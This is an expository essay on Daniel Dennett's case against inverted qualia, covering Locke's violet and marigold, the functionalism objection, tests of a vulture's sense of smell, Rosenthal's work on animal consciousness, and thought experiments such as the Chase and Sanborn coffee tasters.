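# Can Science Refute Inverted Qualia? Dennett's Argument and Its Critics

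## What the inverted-qualia hypothesis says

The inverted-qualia hypothesis is the idea that two people could use the same words, sort objects the same way and react alike, while their experiences differed systematically. In the usual example, ripe tomatoes give one person the kind of experience that grass gives the other, and grass gives the first person the kind that tomatoes give the second. Philosophers have discussed such cases, mostly involving colour and often under the name "inverted spectrum", since the seventeenth century. Many have concluded that science cannot describe everything about the mind. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher of mind who taught at Tufts University, disagreed. He held that any difference worth asking about would show up in how people tend to react and in the workings of their brains.

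### Qualia

"Qualia" (singular "quale") is the philosophers' word for the ways things look, taste, smell or feel to someone, taken as properties of the experience itself. Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, gives the example of a glass of milk at sunset. The particular way the milk looks to the person drinking it is one quale, the way it tastes is another, and the way it sounds as they swallow is a third.

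According to Kind's *Qualia* (2026), Charles Sanders Peirce brought the word "qualia" into philosophy in the late nineteenth century, and C. I. Lewis gave it wider currency in the twentieth. Lewis used it for the properties of private, picture-like images that he took to stand between the mind and the world. Later philosophers mostly gave up the images but kept the word for such things as how milk looks to someone. Michael Tye remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it is difficult to deny that there are qualia in this loose sense.

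Dennett was attacking a more loaded notion of qualia. He says that qualia are traditionally credited with four features that make them unlike any ordinary property. On this view, they are *ineffable*, meaning that nobody can tell another person exactly how something tastes, however eloquent the speaker or willing the listener. They are also *intrinsic*. A thing has an intrinsic property in itself, whatever its relations to other things, whereas a relational property depends on those relations. Kind illustrates the difference with mass and weight. A brick keeps its mass on the Moon but weighs less there, because weight also depends on gravity. The two features are traditionally connected, because if a quale is simple, with no parts or structure, there is nothing in it to describe.

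Qualia are also supposed to be *private*, meaning that no test of behaviour or physiology could detect them, so nobody can compare their own with someone else's. They are supposed to be *directly apprehensible* too, meaning that people know their own qualia simply by having the experience, without inference or instruments.

The second feature is less clear than the brick example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) warns that the intuitive distinction probably combines several different distinctions. The metaphysician David Lewis tried to define the distinction and admitted that he had failed. Dennett thinks that until somebody succeeds, calling qualia intrinsic is "an empty gesture at best".

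Dennett illustrates the traditional notion with an "intuition pump", his term for a thought experiment designed to draw out an intuition. Suppose a winery replaces its human tasters with a machine that analyzes a sample poured into a funnel, then prints a chemical assay and commentary about a velvety Pinot that lacks stamina. The machine beats the human tasters on every test of accuracy and consistency. Many people feel that it still lacks what a person has when tasting and enjoying a wine. Dennett says that anyone who feels this believes in qualia in the sense he rejects. Not every defender of qualia accepts all four features, however. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, defines qualia only as the features by which experiences resemble and differ from each other qualitatively.

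### Locke's violet and marigold

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic case of inversion in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689). He supposed that a violet produced in one man's mind the "idea" that a marigold produced in another's, and vice versa. Locke used "idea" to mean whatever appears to the mind in perception.

Such a pair would never discover that colors look different to them. Both men learned the word "blue" as children, from people pointing at violets and the sky, and each attached it to whatever appearance those things regularly gave him. So both call violets blue, both fetch the violet when someone asks for the blue flower, and neither mistakes it for a marigold. To do this, each man needs only that his own color appearances stay constant, and they do. Locke concluded that the difference "could never be known", because one man's mind cannot pass into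 another man's body to see what appears there.

Locke's passage comes from a chapter on true and false ideas. His point was that neither man's idea would be false, since each distinguishes one kind of thing from another. He thought that people's ideas were in fact mostly very alike. He said there were many reasons for this opinion but gave none, and added that the contrary supposition would be of little use even if someone could prove it. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had already taken a different view in the 1670s. He allowed that people see black and white much alike, but doubted that many have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue.

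Locke's two men differ "by the different structure of our organs", so they are not physical duplicates. An anatomist who understood eyes and nerves well enough might detect a difference that conversation could not reveal. Locke ruled out only one way of finding out, which is getting inside the other man's mind.

Modern versions usually swap every hue at once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Alex Byrne arranges the hues in a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. A character called Invert experiences each hue the way her counterpart Nonvert, whose color experience is normal, experiences the opposite one. Tomatoes are still red, and Invert still calls them red.

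Locke's case concerns two people whose color experiences have been inverted relative to each other since birth. Ludwig Wittgenstein seems to have been the first to describe an inversion within one person over time. In his example, a man says that today he sees everything red as blue and vice versa, and remarks how cold the glowing coal looks and how warm the clear sky. In Dennett's version, a neurosurgeon tampers with someone's brain overnight, and the victim wakes to red grass and a yellow sky. Nobody else sees anything odd, so the change must be in the victim.

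The one-person version of the hypothesis looks like a great improvement on Locke's two-person version, in which nobody has both people's experiences and so nobody can compare them. The surgeon's victim has had both kinds of experience and can credibly report the change. Investigators could even trace the rewired nerves. This made talk of qualia seem respectable again, since claims about them now appeared open to evidence. The comparison does rely on the victim's memory, which is where Dennett attacks it. Shoemaker also used the one-person case to support the two-person case. He argued that if someone's colour experience can differ from other people's for a while, it could do so for a whole life, and that person would have no change to report.

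### The threat to functionalism

Whether any of this is a problem for a science of the mind depends on what such a science can draw on, and dispositions are a large part of that. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass has this property even if nobody ever strikes it, because the property depends, roughly, on what the glass would do if struck. A *reactive disposition* is a person's standing tendency to respond in a certain way to a stimulus, and the responses include inner ones such as liking, recalling and judging. A dinner guest who hides their disgust while swallowing something foul still has the reaction in this sense.

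Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other mental states. Janet Levin gives an admittedly simplistic account of pain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004). Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this account, any state that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in neurons or in a Martian's silicon. The links to other states distinguish functionalism from behaviourism, which tried to define mental states by dispositions to outward behaviour alone. A man who believes that it will rain may leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet, so predicting what he does requires knowing his desires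 as well as his belief.

In 1972 Ned Block and Jerry Fodor turned the old puzzle about colours into an objection to functionalism. Stripped down, it runs:

1. If functionalism is true, two creatures that are alike in every functional respect are alike in every mental respect.
2. There could be two creatures, alike in every functional respect, whose colour qualia are inverted relative to each other.
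3. So functionalism is false.

The first premise only states the theory, so the argument rests mainly on the second. If the second is true, someone could list every cause and effect of Invert's experience of a tomato, and every link between that experience and her other thoughts, and the list would fit Nonvert's experience equally well. It would therefore leave out how the tomato looks to either of them.

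Locke's story does not establish the second premise. Its two men talk and act alike, but a functionalist can accept that people who behave alike may differ in how their inner states affect one another. The objection needs a pair whose inner states also affect one another in the same way. An inversion argument against physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical, needs a still closer match, because any functional difference is also a physical one, but people can differ physically without differing functionally. Invert and Nonvert would have to be alike in every detail of their brains. The closer the match, the harder it is to be confident that their qualia could still differ.

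The friends of qualia, then, believe in a *residue*, meaning whatever would remain of a quale once every disposition and every detectable brain difference is accounted for. *Qualia realists* hold that qualia are real and that there is more to them than dispositions.

### Conceivable, possible, detectable

Arguments about inversion often slide between three claims, that it is conceivable, that it is possible, and that nobody could detect it.

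Inversion is conceivable if the story contains no contradiction that reflection alone could expose. Most people find that it contains none. But a coherent story may still describe something that could not happen. Byrne's example is gold. Nobody could have worked out by reflection alone that gold has the atomic number 79, so it was once coherent to suppose that it had some other number. Yet, on the usual view, nothing with another number could be gold. Block and Fodor seem to have inferred that inversion is possible directly from its coherence, and Byrne questions that inference. He also points out that, if the inference is sound, inversion is a needlessly elaborate way to refute functionalism. It is just as coherent to imagine a functional duplicate with no experience at all, a "zombie" in the philosophers' sense, and that would refute functionalism without any appeal to colours.

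Dennett does not dispute that people can vividly imagine waking up to red grass, but he denies that they have thereby imagined a swap of intrinsic, private properties. He regards the swap as a theory about the scene, not part of what they pictured. Asked by himself whether spectrum inversion is impossible, he answers "Yes and no". He thinks inversion as philosophers have classically debated it is impossible, but something very like it is perfectly possible.

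Inversion scenarios also differ in who could detect the inversion and by what means. Wittgenstein's man detects his own inversion, and his friends learn of it when he tells them. Conversation would not reveal the inversion between Locke's two men, though dissection might. The objection to functionalism requires an inversion that no functional test could detect, whether by questioning, sorting tasks or any other means. Someone can therefore grant that experiences might be inverted but insist that the inversion would always leave traces, which is close to Dennett's position.

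Verificationism is the view that a claim has no factual meaning if no possible evidence could bear on it. The logical positivists, who defended it in the 1920s and 1930s, sometimes used the inverted spectrum as an example. They held that if nothing could count for or against the statement that one man's blue is another man's yellow, the statement is neither true nor false. Critics accuse Dennett of relying on the same principle.

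### To quine

The title *Quining Qualia* plays on the name of the American logician W. V. Quine. In *The Philosophical Lexicon*, a satirical dictionary that turns philosophers' surnames into common words, Dennett (1987) recalls writing a lecture one night in September 1969, jotting down the heading "quining intentions" and deciding he should define the verb. By morning he had written about a dozen such definitions but no lecture. The dictionary defines "quine" as "to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant". According to the entry, some philosophers have quined classes, and some have even quined physical objects.

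Taken literally, the title "Quining Qualia" implies that qualia are real. Dennett calls it ironic but adds that he is not kidding. He first presented the paper at University College London in November 1978. At Oxford the next year, the philosopher John Foster replied that qualia should not be quined but fostered, and the *Lexicon* then added an entry for "foster". The paper circulated for years in typescript, and the fourth version appeared in *Consciousness in Modern Science* in 1988.

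Dennett accepts that people have conscious experiences, and that those experiences have properties which make them the experiences they are. But he argues that none of these properties is special in any of the ways philosophers have traditionally supposed, so that, strictly speaking, "there simply are no qualia at all". On his view, when two people's experiences differ, they differ in what each person can tell apart and how each reacts, and ordinary objective tests can discover the difference.

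## The vulture and the turkey: how Dennett would test another creature's experience

If ordinary tests can show how two people's experiences differ, they should work as well on an animal that cannot describe its own. A turkey vulture eats rotting carcasses with apparent appetite, though most people would gag. Does a carcass smell to the vulture the way it smells to us, or more the way roast turkey smells to us?

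People outside philosophy ask this sort of question too. One wrote to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer the public's questions, to ask whether a dog that rolls in dead animals has a completely different sensation from his owner's or smells the same thing and just likes it better. It is unclear whether Dennett ever published the comparison with roast turkey, so the vulture example is best treated as an illustration of his method.

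### Four vultures

There are at least four possibilities for how a carcass smells to a vulture. The vulture might hardly smell the carcass at all and find it by sight. It might smell what we smell and hate it, but eat because it is hungry. It might smell what we smell and love it. Or the carcass might smell to it the way roast turkey smells to us.

One way to make the roast-turkey answer testable is to use a quality space, a map of experiences in which distance represents how different they seem to the subject. On a human map of smells, carrion lies close to faeces and rotten eggs and far from roast turkey, which lies close to other roast meats. If carrion smells to the vulture as it does to us, it should also lie close to faeces and rotten eggs on the vulture's map. If it smells to the vulture as roast turkey does to us, it should lie close to the bird's other good foods and far from anything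 the bird avoids.

Researchers can draw such a map without asking the animal anything. They train a bird to peck a key when it smells carrion and to leave the key alone otherwise. Then they release new odours and count the pecks. The more pecks a new odour draws, the closer it is to carrion on that bird's map.

| Hypothesis | Approach and avoidance | Learning and preference | Brain response | What would refute it |
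|---|---|---|---|---|
| It hardly smells the carcass | Goes to meat it can see and misses meat it cannot | Cannot learn to use the odour as a signal | Little activity in the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell | The bird finds hidden carcasses by their odour |
| It smells what we smell and hates it | Keeps away from the odour once it has eaten | Learns to avoid places that smell of carrion; picks scentless meat over reeking meat | Circuits that drive retching and withdrawal respond | A well-fed bird works for the odour alone |
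| It smells what we smell and likes it | Seeks out the odour, hungry or not | Works for the odour; confuses it with the foul odours that people find similar | Appetite circuits respond; carrion and other foul odours set off similar patterns | The bird's confusions do not match ours |
| It smells carrion as we smell roast turkey | Seeks out the odour, hungry or not | Works for the odour; treats it as close to its other foods | Appetite circuits respond; carrion and other foods set off similar patterns | The bird lumps carrion with things it refuses to eat |

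A vulture's approach to carrion is weak evidence that it likes the smell, since a man who hates the smell of the tannery where he works could still follow it to get there. So the experimenter has to offer the odour without the meat, to a bird that has just eaten, and ideally to one raised on other food that has never learned what the odour leads to. If that bird still works to smell carrion, it is very hard to believe that carrion disgusts it. Brain recordings help too, but only alongside behaviour, because researchers identify an appetite circuit by finding that it is active when animals want to eat.

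The two hypotheses on which the vulture likes the smell predict the same approach and the same eagerness, and differ only over which odours the bird treats as alike. The bird's map might resemble neither of the human ones. A single stench to us could be a dozen distinct smells to a vulture, some of them attractive and some not. In that case, the answer to the original question would be "neither", along with a description of the bird's map.

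Someone could still insist on a fifth vulture, which reacts in every way as if it enjoys its meal, and whose brain works accordingly, but which has the quale that makes us gag. This is the inverted-qualia hypothesis again. Unlike the others, it is compatible with any result in the table, and Dennett thinks that is a reason to drop it.

### What it was like in Leipzig

Taken strictly, the roast-turkey hypothesis is false, and no experiment is needed to show it. Roast turkey reminds many people of family holidays, but it doesn't remind vultures of anything like that. How much this matters depends on what counts as part of "the way it smells". In *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett includes all such associations. He makes the case first with humans, as practice for the harder case of animals.

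Dennett asks what it was like to be a Lutheran in Leipzig in 1725, hearing one of Bach's chorale cantatas for the first time. These listeners were biologically much like people now, but Bach built the cantatas around hymn tunes they had known all their lives, so each trace of a tune stirred feelings and associations. Modern listeners mostly know those tunes only from Bach, and Mozart, Charlie Parker and the Beatles also shape how they hear the music. Dennett imagines that musicologists discover a lost cantata whose main theme happens to be the first seven notes of "Rudolph the Red-Nosed Reindeer". Nobody who knows the song could hear the piece as the Leipzigers would have heard it.

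This barrier is not mysterious. A historian can list what the Leipzigers knew, felt and expected, compare the list with our own, and so understand the difference in as much detail as anyone wants. But the historian cannot easily have the experience, since that would mean forgetting most of the music written since 1725. Dennett thinks that answering "what is it like to be a vulture?" requires a similar but longer list.

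### What vultures and cats can detect

Ornithologists argued for well over a century about whether vultures smell their food. The answer depends on the species. John James Audubon, the painter of American birds, concluded from experiments in the 1820s that vultures find food by sight. In the 1960s Kenneth Stager released fumes of ethyl mercaptan, a foul-smelling compound that carcasses give off and that gas companies add to natural gas so that people notice leaks. Turkey vultures came to the fumes, though there was no meat. David Houston later laid chicken carcasses on a forest floor in Panama, and turkey vultures found most of them within three days, including ones he had hidden.

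Black vultures live in many of the same places as turkey vultures but find food mainly by sight, and they often reach a carcass by following turkey vultures. In 2017 Nathan Grigg, Andrew Iwaniuk and colleagues compared the brains of the two species. The turkey vulture's olfactory bulb was about four times as large as the black vulture's, although its whole brain was about a fifth smaller. The turkey vulture also had roughly twice as many mitral cells, the neurons that carry smell signals from the bulb to the rest of the brain.

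The turkey vulture clearly smells its food, but carrion may have much less smell to the black vulture. Stager's result is also evidence against the idea that the vulture finds the smell disgusting. It isn't decisive, because wild birds could have learned to follow a smell they dislike. Houston found that his birds preferred fresh carcasses to rotten ones when given the choice, so an ordinary feeding trial was enough to show that a carcass doesn't smell better to a vulture the more it stinks to us.

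Dennett thinks that animals, including people, avoid some odours and seek out others for reasons that may lie in the lives of distant ancestors, which left built-in biases in their descendants' quality spaces. He also allows that some biases never had any use and arose by chance. Rotten meat is dangerous to us, while a vulture's very acidic stomach kills many of the microbes in it, so it would be odd if the two species had inherited the same reaction to the smell.

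The evidence is clearer for cats because it includes a genetic cause. Mammals taste sugar with a receptor built from two proteins. In 2005 Xia Li, Joseph Brand and colleagues reported that the cat's version of the gene for one of them, *Tas1r2*, is missing 247 base pairs of DNA. The loss garbles the rest of the gene's instructions, so cats can't make a working protein from it. They found the same deletion in the tiger and the cheetah. Consistent with this, cats show no preference for sugared water over plain water.

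Someone who says a cat is savouring the sweetness of a bowl of ice cream is wrong. The cat may well enjoy the ice cream, but it must be enjoying something else, most likely the fat. The genetic evidence alone would not quite prove this, since a cat might in principle detect sugar by some other route. Combined with the cat's indifference to sugar, it makes a strong case that doesn't depend on access to the cat's mind.

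### Pooh, Bambi and Billy the bat

Later in *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett turns this kind of correction into a game for two players. The first imagines what it is like to be some creature, and the second tries to show that the first is wrong.

The first player begins with Pooh, a teddy bear who is thinking how nice some honey would be for breakfast. The second player easily rejects this, because a teddy bear has no working sense organs, no stomach, and no means of telling honey from anything else, so it is not like anything to be one. The first player then offers Bambi, who admires an orange sunset until it reminds him of the hunter's jacket. The second player replies that deer do not distinguish colours such as orange, though they may have some limited colour vision.

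The next story is about Billy the bat, who perceives through his sonar that the thing swooping towards him is not his cousin Bob but an eagle, with its pinfeathers spread and its talons ready. The second player objects that a bat's echolocation works over only a few metres, and the first replies that the eagle was already just two metres away. The second player then has to consider whether a bat can tell spread feathers from closed ones by echo, whether it identifies objects by sonar or only tracks them, and whether it can recognise its relatives. Dennett says that somebody will have to design experiments to answer these questions.

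Dennett uses the game to challenge Thomas Nagel, whose 1974 paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" argued that no amount of knowledge from the outside would tell us the answer. Dennett rejects this, citing what biologists had already worked out. Bats change the pattern of their squeaks as they go from searching for prey to approaching it and then homing in. The squeaks are loud, but they would not bother the bat, because a muscle shuts down its ears in time with each one. We can therefore rule out any account of a bat's life in which its own noise deafens it.

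Dennett calls this kind of account heterophenomenology. An outsider uses the evidence to describe how the world seems to a subject. With people, the evidence is mostly what they say. Animals cannot describe their experience, which makes the job harder, but Dennett thinks an outsider can still do it by going back and forth between the animal's brain, behaviour and surroundings. He applies this method to the question of whether animals have secrets. To keep a secret, an animal must know something that others do not, know that they do not know it, and be able to keep it that way. Antelopes live in herds, where all of them soon see whatever one sees, so he concludes that they have never had any use for secrets and almost certainly have none. Bats hunt more or less alone, so they meet at least one of the conditions.

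The game ends when no critic can find positive grounds for rejecting a description. Dennett says that we should then accept it, for the time being, as an accurate account of what it is like to be that creature. Acceptance should be provisional because critics can rely on mistaken facts. In the same book, Dennett wrongly writes that dogs and cats have no colour vision. Dogs have two kinds of colour-sensitive cone cells and can tell blue from yellow. If a player used Dennett's claim to correct a story about a dog and a blue ball, another player could use these facts to overturn the correction.

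Winning the game does not turn anyone into a bat, but Dennett thinks people who feel cheated by this have confused knowing about a bat's experience with having it. He also borrows a point from the philosopher Kathleen Akins. Suppose bat experiences have some inner quality beyond everything bats can detect and do, and someone became acquainted with it by magic while knowing nothing about how bats perceive. That person still would not know what it is like to be a bat. This makes it less obvious why anyone should want such a quality, though it does not show that there is none.

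### Is your blue my blue?

Dennett treats the old puzzle about other people's colours in the same way. If I wonder whether your blue is my blue, he says, I can coherently be asking only whether our *discrimination profiles* roughly match, meaning the patterns of what each of us can and cannot tell apart over a wide range of conditions. These profiles do differ: some people cannot tell certain reds from certain greens, and standard tests can identify them in minutes. Once tests have established two people's profiles, Dennett sees no further question about whether their blues are the same.

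Most people feel that there is a further question, because an experience seems to contain something that no description captures. Dennett explains this feeling with the cry of the osprey, a fish-eating hawk. He imagines that he has never heard one but has read in his bird book that it makes short, sharp, cheeping whistles that sound annoyed. This description rules out many birds but still fits many others. When he finally sees an osprey and hears it call, he thinks, "So *that's* what it sounds like!" He seems to have grasped something that a thousand words would have missed, and he feels like naming it "S".

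But he knows less about S than it seems. After one hearing, he doesn't know enough about ospreys to tell whether a cry half an octave higher would also be an osprey's. He also doesn't know enough about himself to tell which small changes in the sound he would fail to notice, or whether the same sound would strike him the same way on another day. He has discovered that he has some sort of detector, but he doesn't yet know what it detects. He could find out by testing it on many sounds in many conditions, and other people could run the tests as well as he could.

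Dennett explains why the words run out by comparing the case to a spy's trick. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for spying on its atomic bomb project, tore a Jell-O box in half and sent a piece to each of two contacts so that they could identify each other. The trick works because a torn edge is so complicated that a forger could hardly reproduce it, whereas anyone could match a straight cut. Call the shape of one torn edge M. There is no handy description of M, and if there were, a forger could use it. The practical way to specify M is to hold up the other half of the box and say that M is whatever shape fits this.

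According to Dennett, a person who concentrates on an experience and says "I mean *this*" is likewise holding up their half of the box. The property they mean is out in the world for anyone to investigate, but they can pick it out only by pointing to their own response to it. Their experience is private in the sense that nobody else has quite the same detector, and hard to describe because the detector is so sensitive, but science can still study it. In *Qualia Disqualified* Dennett adds that reconstructing the missing half from complete information would be "not impossible, just difficult".

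We should therefore not expect a short phrase to capture how carrion smells to a vulture. The best brief description may be "the way this nose responds to carcasses", and a full answer would take volumes of chemistry and neuroscience.

A discrimination profile leaves out whether a creature likes what it smells, which matters a good deal in the vulture's case. Two creatures could tell the same smells apart while one hurried towards carrion and the other fled from it. Dennett would count that as a difference in their experience too, because he identifies the way things are for a subject with the whole set of its reactive dispositions. A vulture with our powers of discrimination and none of our disgust would share part of our experience of carrion and lack another part. On his view, there would be no further question of whether the smell itself was the same.

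### Is it like anything to be a vulture?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* distinguishes the question of which animals are conscious from the question of what their experiences, if any, are like. The tests on the vulture concern the second question and seem to assume that the vulture has experiences. Dennett raises this objection against himself. Every move in the bat game rules something out. The game may show that a bat is not conscious of orange sunsets or distant eagles, but much of what a brain does is unconscious, and the game doesn't rule out that everything a bat's brain does is unconscious, in which case bats would be flying zombies.

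Dennett replies partly by rejecting the picture behind the objection, in which a conscious somebody inside the creature reads what its brain measures. The biologist Richard Dawkins, explaining how a bat could work out its speed from the pitch of its echoes, compares the on-board computer in the bat's brain to the automatic instrument in a police speed trap. Readers naturally ask whether the bat also has something corresponding to the police officer. Dennett thinks that neither bats nor people have such an inner officer, so failing to find one in a bat does not show that anything is missing.

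He also complains that the objection treats consciousness as a light that is either on or off. Even in our own case, he says, we cannot draw a line between conscious and unconscious states. The remaining question is how much evidence it is reasonable to demand. We accept other people's accounts of their experience unless we have some reason not to, and he thinks he is only extending the same courtesy to bats. He admits that he has proved nothing about what bats lack, but compares this to being unable to prove that mushrooms are not spaceships spying on us.

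Dennett's comparison with other people is weaker than he makes it sound, because people can say whether they noticed something, and they sometimes respond to things they say they never saw. David Rosenthal, a philosopher at the City University of New York who had argued with Dennett about consciousness since 1990, emphasizes such cases in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025). People with damage to the primary visual cortex often insist that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when experimenters press them to guess what is there, they are typically right more than 80 per cent of the time. This condition is called blindsight. In the 1960s researchers at Cambridge removed the same area of cortex from a monkey called Helen, who eventually could get around obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in mid-air. Rosenthal infers from the human patients that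 she did all this without conscious sight.

If so, a vulture might follow a smell for miles, choose between carcasses and pass every test in the table without consciously smelling anything. Rosenthal concludes that such behaviour shows that an animal has mental states but cannot show that they are conscious. He thinks that requires a theory of what makes a state conscious, and here he sides with Dennett. He quotes *Animal consciousness*, where Dennett (1995) held that researchers should first work out a theory for human beings alone and only then see which of its features apply to which animals. Many who now study animal minds reject this rule, arguing that nobody agrees on a theory. Rosenthal replies that there was once no acceptable theory of motion either, and that this was no reason to study motion without one.

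Rosenthal disagrees with Dennett about what follows from the rule. He takes Dennett to have concluded that animals are probably never in conscious states. Dennett's language in *Consciousness Explained* is milder, since he grants animals a sort of consciousness that is "dramatically truncated, compared to ours". But his later doubts about training give Rosenthal's reading some support. An animal that presses a button for a reward may be giving a conditioned response to an unconscious state, and Dennett did not think such presses could replace a verbal report. The same doubt applies to a vulture pecking a key. The pecks still show which odours the bird can tell apart, but it is harder to treat them as the bird's account of how things seem to it.

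On Rosenthal's own theory, a state is conscious when its owner has a thought, usually unnoticed, that they are in that state. He argues that many animals must have simple thoughts of this kind because they have to learn which sensations go together. A young vulture, for example, would have to connect the smell of a carcass with the sight of one. So he expects many animals to have conscious sensations, but not conscious thoughts, because they lack language.

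Rosenthal also thinks an experiment can support this. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported on three macaques that had lost the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys had learned to touch the place on a screen where a light had appeared, and on some trials they could instead touch a spot that meant "nothing there". When the light fell in the damaged half of their vision, they chose "nothing there" if that option was available, and often touched the right place if it was not. When the light fell in the healthy half, they never chose "nothing there". Rosenthal infers that they saw the light consciously in the healthy half, and that Dennett's worry about training does not arise, because the test picks out *unconscious* seeing. He suggests similar experiments on animals' failure to notice changes in a scene, which researchers have already demonstrated in pigeons.

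It is easy to imagine a version of this test for smell, with a vulture that can peck a key for "no odour". But a monkey might touch "nothing there" whenever its visual signal is weak, and a signal from the healthy half is strong whether or not it is conscious. Rosenthal raises the same difficulty against a rival method for detecting consciousness in animals, and it is not clear that his own method avoids it.

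## Why Dennett thinks nothing private is left over

If a vulture behaved in every way as if it loved carrion but had the quale that makes people gag, no test an ornithologist could devise would reveal that quale. A believer in qualia can reply that this only shows the limits of testing, because the vulture would know how the carcass smelled. Dennett wrote *Quining Qualia* largely to block this reply. He argues that if a quale can go undetected by every outside observer, it can also go undetected by the creature that has it.

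Dennett makes the case with a series of fifteen intuition pumps, because he thinks the everyday notion of qualia is too muddled for rigorous argument. The first shows where he thinks the muddle begins. He watches someone eat steaming cauliflower, the smell of which makes him faintly sick, and it occurs to him that cauliflower must taste different to her. This is an ordinary thought. The same food can clearly taste different at different times, as his own orange juice tastes less sweet after a bite of pancake with maple syrup. But it is then easy to think of "the way it tastes to her" as something we could separate, at least in principle, from her liking for it, her memories and everything she goes on to do. Dennett calls this the big mistake, because nobody has yet given a reason to think that anything would remain once we had stripped the rest away.

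### The Brainstorm machine

Dennett imagines a machine, like the one in the 1983 film *Brainstorm*, that fits on your head and feeds your visual experience into his brain. With his eyes shut, he correctly reports everything you are looking at, except that he marvels at the yellow sky and the red grass. He seems to have discovered that your colours are inverted relative to his, though Locke thought nobody could find this out.

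Then the technician pulls out the cable, turns the plug round and pushes it back in. Now Dennett reports a blue sky and green grass. The technician has only the two people's reports to adjust the machine by, and would naturally choose the plug position in which those reports agree. But the reports of Locke's two men agree whether or not their colours are inverted, so a machine adjusted in this way would show a match in every case.

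Joining each brain cell to its exact counterpart would be a neutral way to set up the cable only if the two people's brains were wired alike, but Locke supposed that his two men had differently built organs. Dennett concludes that nobody could compare two people's qualia even with perfect technology.

### Two operations with one result

The one-person version of the story seemed to avoid this problem because the victim of the overnight surgery remembers green grass and can make the comparison alone. Dennett points out that the surgeons could have made the grass seem to have changed color the next morning in at least two ways.

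The surgeons could have inverted an early channel, such as one in the optic nerve, so that everything later in the process runs opposite to normal. By hypothesis, this inverts the victim's qualia. Or they could have left the visual pathway alone and inverted the memory links that the brain uses, usually without the person noticing, to compare today's colours with earlier ones. By hypothesis, this leaves his qualia as they were. Grass gives him the same quale today as it did yesterday, but it astonishes him because he misremembers yesterday's.

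Both operations produce the same shock and the same exclamations. A careful victim should therefore say that something has happened either to his qualia or to his memory-linked reactions, and wonder which. A brain surgeon might be able to tell him. He cannot find out by attending to his experience, although that was supposed to be enough. Dennett compares the victim's memory to the cable in the Brainstorm machine. It links two experiences, and the victim cannot tell by introspection whether the link is the right way round.

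In *The Qualities of Qualia* (1997), David de Léon, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, defends the traditional notion of qualia against Dennett. Dennett assumes that the two operations are possible and would feel exactly alike. De Léon grants the operations only for the sake of argument, and thinks the assumption is hard to judge until somebody explains how the brain decides that a colour looks different from before.

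The suddenness of the change matters. People are often unsure whether a slow drift has altered how something looks, and a believer in qualia can admit this. But if someone replaces a blue painting with a yellow one in front of you, you seem to know for certain that your experience has changed. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, regret that so many of Dennett's other cases involve slow and subtle changes, because readers have taken him to be showing only that people sometimes make mistakes. They think the surgery case supports the stronger conclusion that people don't know which quale they have, even when they feel most certain.

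### Chase and Sanborn

The best-known slow case is about two coffee tasters. Dennett first published it in 1981, and Alter, Kind and Howell (2024) include it in their collection of fifty puzzles about the mind.

Dennett imagines two men, Chase and Sanborn, who work for Maxwell House and make sure that the coffee tastes the same year after year. After six years, Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys the job. When he arrived, he thought Maxwell House was the best-tasting coffee in the world. He says it tastes just the same today, but he has become a more sophisticated coffee drinker and no longer likes that taste.

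Sanborn, who started shortly before Chase, says he also used to love the coffee and now doesn't care for it. But he insists that his tastes haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with some other part of the machinery that analyses flavours, so that Maxwell House no longer gives him the taste he loved. If it did, he would still love it. The other tasters all agree that the coffee is the same, and he notices no change from one day to the next, so he concludes that the problem is his alone.

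Both men used to like the coffee and now dislike it. They disagree only about why. Dennett lists three possibilities for each of them.

| | Chase | Sanborn |
|---|---|---|
| (a) He is right | His qualia have stayed the same and his standards have changed | His qualia have changed and his standards have stayed the same |
| (b) He is wrong | His qualia have drifted too slowly for him to notice, and his standards have stayed the same | His qualia have stayed the same, and his standards have changed without his knowing |
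| (c) He is partly right | Both have changed somewhat | Both have changed somewhat |

If either Chase or Sanborn is wrong, he is in the state that the other describes. Dennett explains how Sanborn could be mistaken by what he calls a nostalgia effect. People who go back to their old classroom are surprised at how small the desks are. Perhaps the brain stores a remembered size as a multiple of an internal standard that grows with the child, so adults remember the desks as larger than they were. Sanborn's memory of the wonderful coffee he used to drink could be wrong in a similar way.

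### What blind tastings could show

Dennett thinks that tests could help to decide between these possibilities. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee in a blind tasting when the sips are only minutes apart, his claim that Maxwell House tastes just as it did six years ago deserves little trust. If he does superbly in blind tastings and knows a great deal about styles of coffee, that supports his claim to have become more sophisticated.

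Physiological evidence could also help. Researchers might find a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds, which would support his claim that his perception has changed but his judgement has not. Dennett gives a real example from vision. Certain patterns make people see an edge where the paper is blank, and many psychologists had thought that this illusion came from higher-level interpretation. In 1984 Rüdiger von der Heydt and colleagues found that neurons at a fairly early stage of visual processing respond to the illusory edges as they do to real ones. This suggests that the illusion arises early but doesn't quite prove it, since signals returning from higher areas could cause the activity.

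These tests work best when one factor has changed a lot and the other hardly at all. On the traditional picture, what Chase does depends on the qualia the coffee produces in him and how he tends to react to them. Every behavioural test measures their combined effect. Suppose, for illustration, that Chase would once have given the coffee nine out of ten and now gives it four. A change in his standards could account for all five points, as he believes, or for four of them, with a small change in his qualia accounting for the other. Dennett doubts that any test could distinguish these explanations. If Chase now takes longer to answer, for example, he might be adjusting to strange qualia, or he might be thinking harder about the coffee.

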